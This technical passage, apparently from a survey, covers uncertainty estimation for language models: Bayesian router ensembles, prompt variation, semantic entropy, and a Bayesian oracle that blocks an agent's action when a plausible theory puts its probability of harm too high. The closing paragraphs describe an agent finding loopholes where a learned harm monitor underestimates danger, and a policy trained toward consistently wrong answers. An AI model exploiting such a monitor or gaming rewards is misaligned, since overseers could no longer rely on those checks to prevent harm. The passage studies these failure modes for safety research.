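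Developers can also vary a network's internal choices. Many large language models are mixtures of experts, in which a small router sends each token (a word or part of one) to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, 2025) replaced the router's fixed choice with a random one, using dropout, small ensembles or variational inference on the router alone. In a model with 3 billion parameters, this improved calibration on familiar data and detection of unfamiliar inputs. Because the experts stay fixed, the method represents uncertainty about which experts to use but not about what they learned.

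Prompts are the easiest thing to vary because changing them requires no training. A developer can ask for the same judgement in several wordings and treat the spread in the answers as uncertainty. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) takes reward uncertainty from either ensembles or prompts and uses it when training the policy. The spread across wordings shows how sensitive the model is to phrasing, but there is no spread if the model makes the same error under every wording.

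### Semantic entropy

Another approach is to ask one model the same question repeatedly and see how much its answers vary. Treating every different wording as a different answer would overstate the variation, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. In 2023 Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed semantic entropy, which groups the answers by meaning and then computes the entropy of the groups' probabilities. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model can check.

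Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers about when a bridge opened. If six mean 1932 and four mean 1930, the semantic entropy is 0.97 bits. If all ten mean 1932, it is 0, although the entropy over the ten wordings is 3.3 bits.

Semantic entropy measures the spread of one model's answers, while ensemble disagreement measures how much the answer distributions vary between models. In the next table, each model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" many times.

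| Answers | Average semantic entropy | Disagreement (mutual information) |
|---|---|---|
| Both models alternate between Canberra and Sydney | 1 bit | 0 |
| One always says Canberra, the other always Sydney | 0 | 1 bit |
| Both always say Sydney | 0 | 0 |

These are the two parts of the entropy split introduced at the start, applied to meanings. Semantic entropy detects only the first case and disagreement only the second. Neither detects the third, where both models repeat the same mistake. Farquhar and colleagues used semantic entropy to detect false answers in 2024, but they limited their claims to arbitrary errors that change from one sample to the next and excluded errors that a model makes consistently.

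High semantic entropy isn't always a sign of ignorance, since a model asked to name a city in France may give ten different correct answers. Further training can also lower semantic entropy without improving accuracy. If a reward model gives higher scores to firm answers, the policy may learn to answer a question with the same wrong date every time, which reduces semantic entropy to zero.

### Bounding the probability of harm

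*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking each action against the plausible theory that gives it the highest probability of harm, instead of averaging over theories. A theory here is a probability distribution over everything the system might observe, together with a probability of harm for each possible action. The system updates the weights of its theories by Bayes' rule and blocks an action if any plausible theory gives it too high a probability of harm.

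To decide which theories are plausible, the method sorts them by posterior weight and keeps the nth one if

P(n|D) ≥ α × [P(1|D) + … + P(n|D)]

Suppose α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true theory. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every action at every time:

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the theories kept

The proof depends on how far Bayes' rule can lower the true theory's weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, that weight never drops below δ times its prior value. This bound is more than α, and the sum in brackets is at most 1, so the true theory then always passes the test. The observations don't have to be independent or come from an unchanging source.

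Suppose four theories started with equal weights and now assess a proposed action as follows.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The weighted average probability of harm is 8.6%, so a system that tolerates 10% would allow the action. With α = 0.1, the method keeps the first three theories and the bound is 30%, but the guarantee holds with a probability of just under 60%. Raising that probability to 95% requires α below 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125, which keeps the fourth theory and raises the bound to 90%. With a million equally weighted theories, the same 95% would require α below 0.00000005. A single far-fetched theory could then block almost any action because the method, like maximin choice, counts unlikely possibilities in full.

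The guarantee requires the true theory to have some prior weight. This is a strong assumption under distribution shift, because a theory has to describe future conditions as well as past ones. In the bank's case, default rates might stay constant under one theory and rise with interest rates under another. While interest rates are steady, both theories fit the records equally well, so their relative weights don't change and a small enough α keeps both. But someone has to include the second theory in the prior, and if no theory in the set is true, the bound doesn't apply.

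Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms, which explodes if a reward exceeds a set limit. A hidden list of ten binary digits determines the average rewards. Because there are only 1,024 possible lists, the system could compute the posterior exactly, and the correct theory was always among those it considered. With a small α, it rejected almost every action, so it caused few explosions but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected an action and often caused explosions. Intermediate values performed much like the ordinary posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

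A system that models the real world would have far too many theories to list. The researchers suggest training a neural network to approximate the posterior, but finding the cautious set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone and requires a search for the most alarming plausible theory before each action. They leave open how to shorten that search, how to work with theories that describe only part of the world, and how to correct for the network's own errors. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites the bound in its case for a "Scientist AI", a system designed to explain the world rather than act in it.

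Approximation errors could bring back the problem with learned rewards. An agent that proposes many actions and carries out those with a low estimated risk is using a learned score to choose among them, so it may select actions whose danger the network underestimates. Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find such loopholes.
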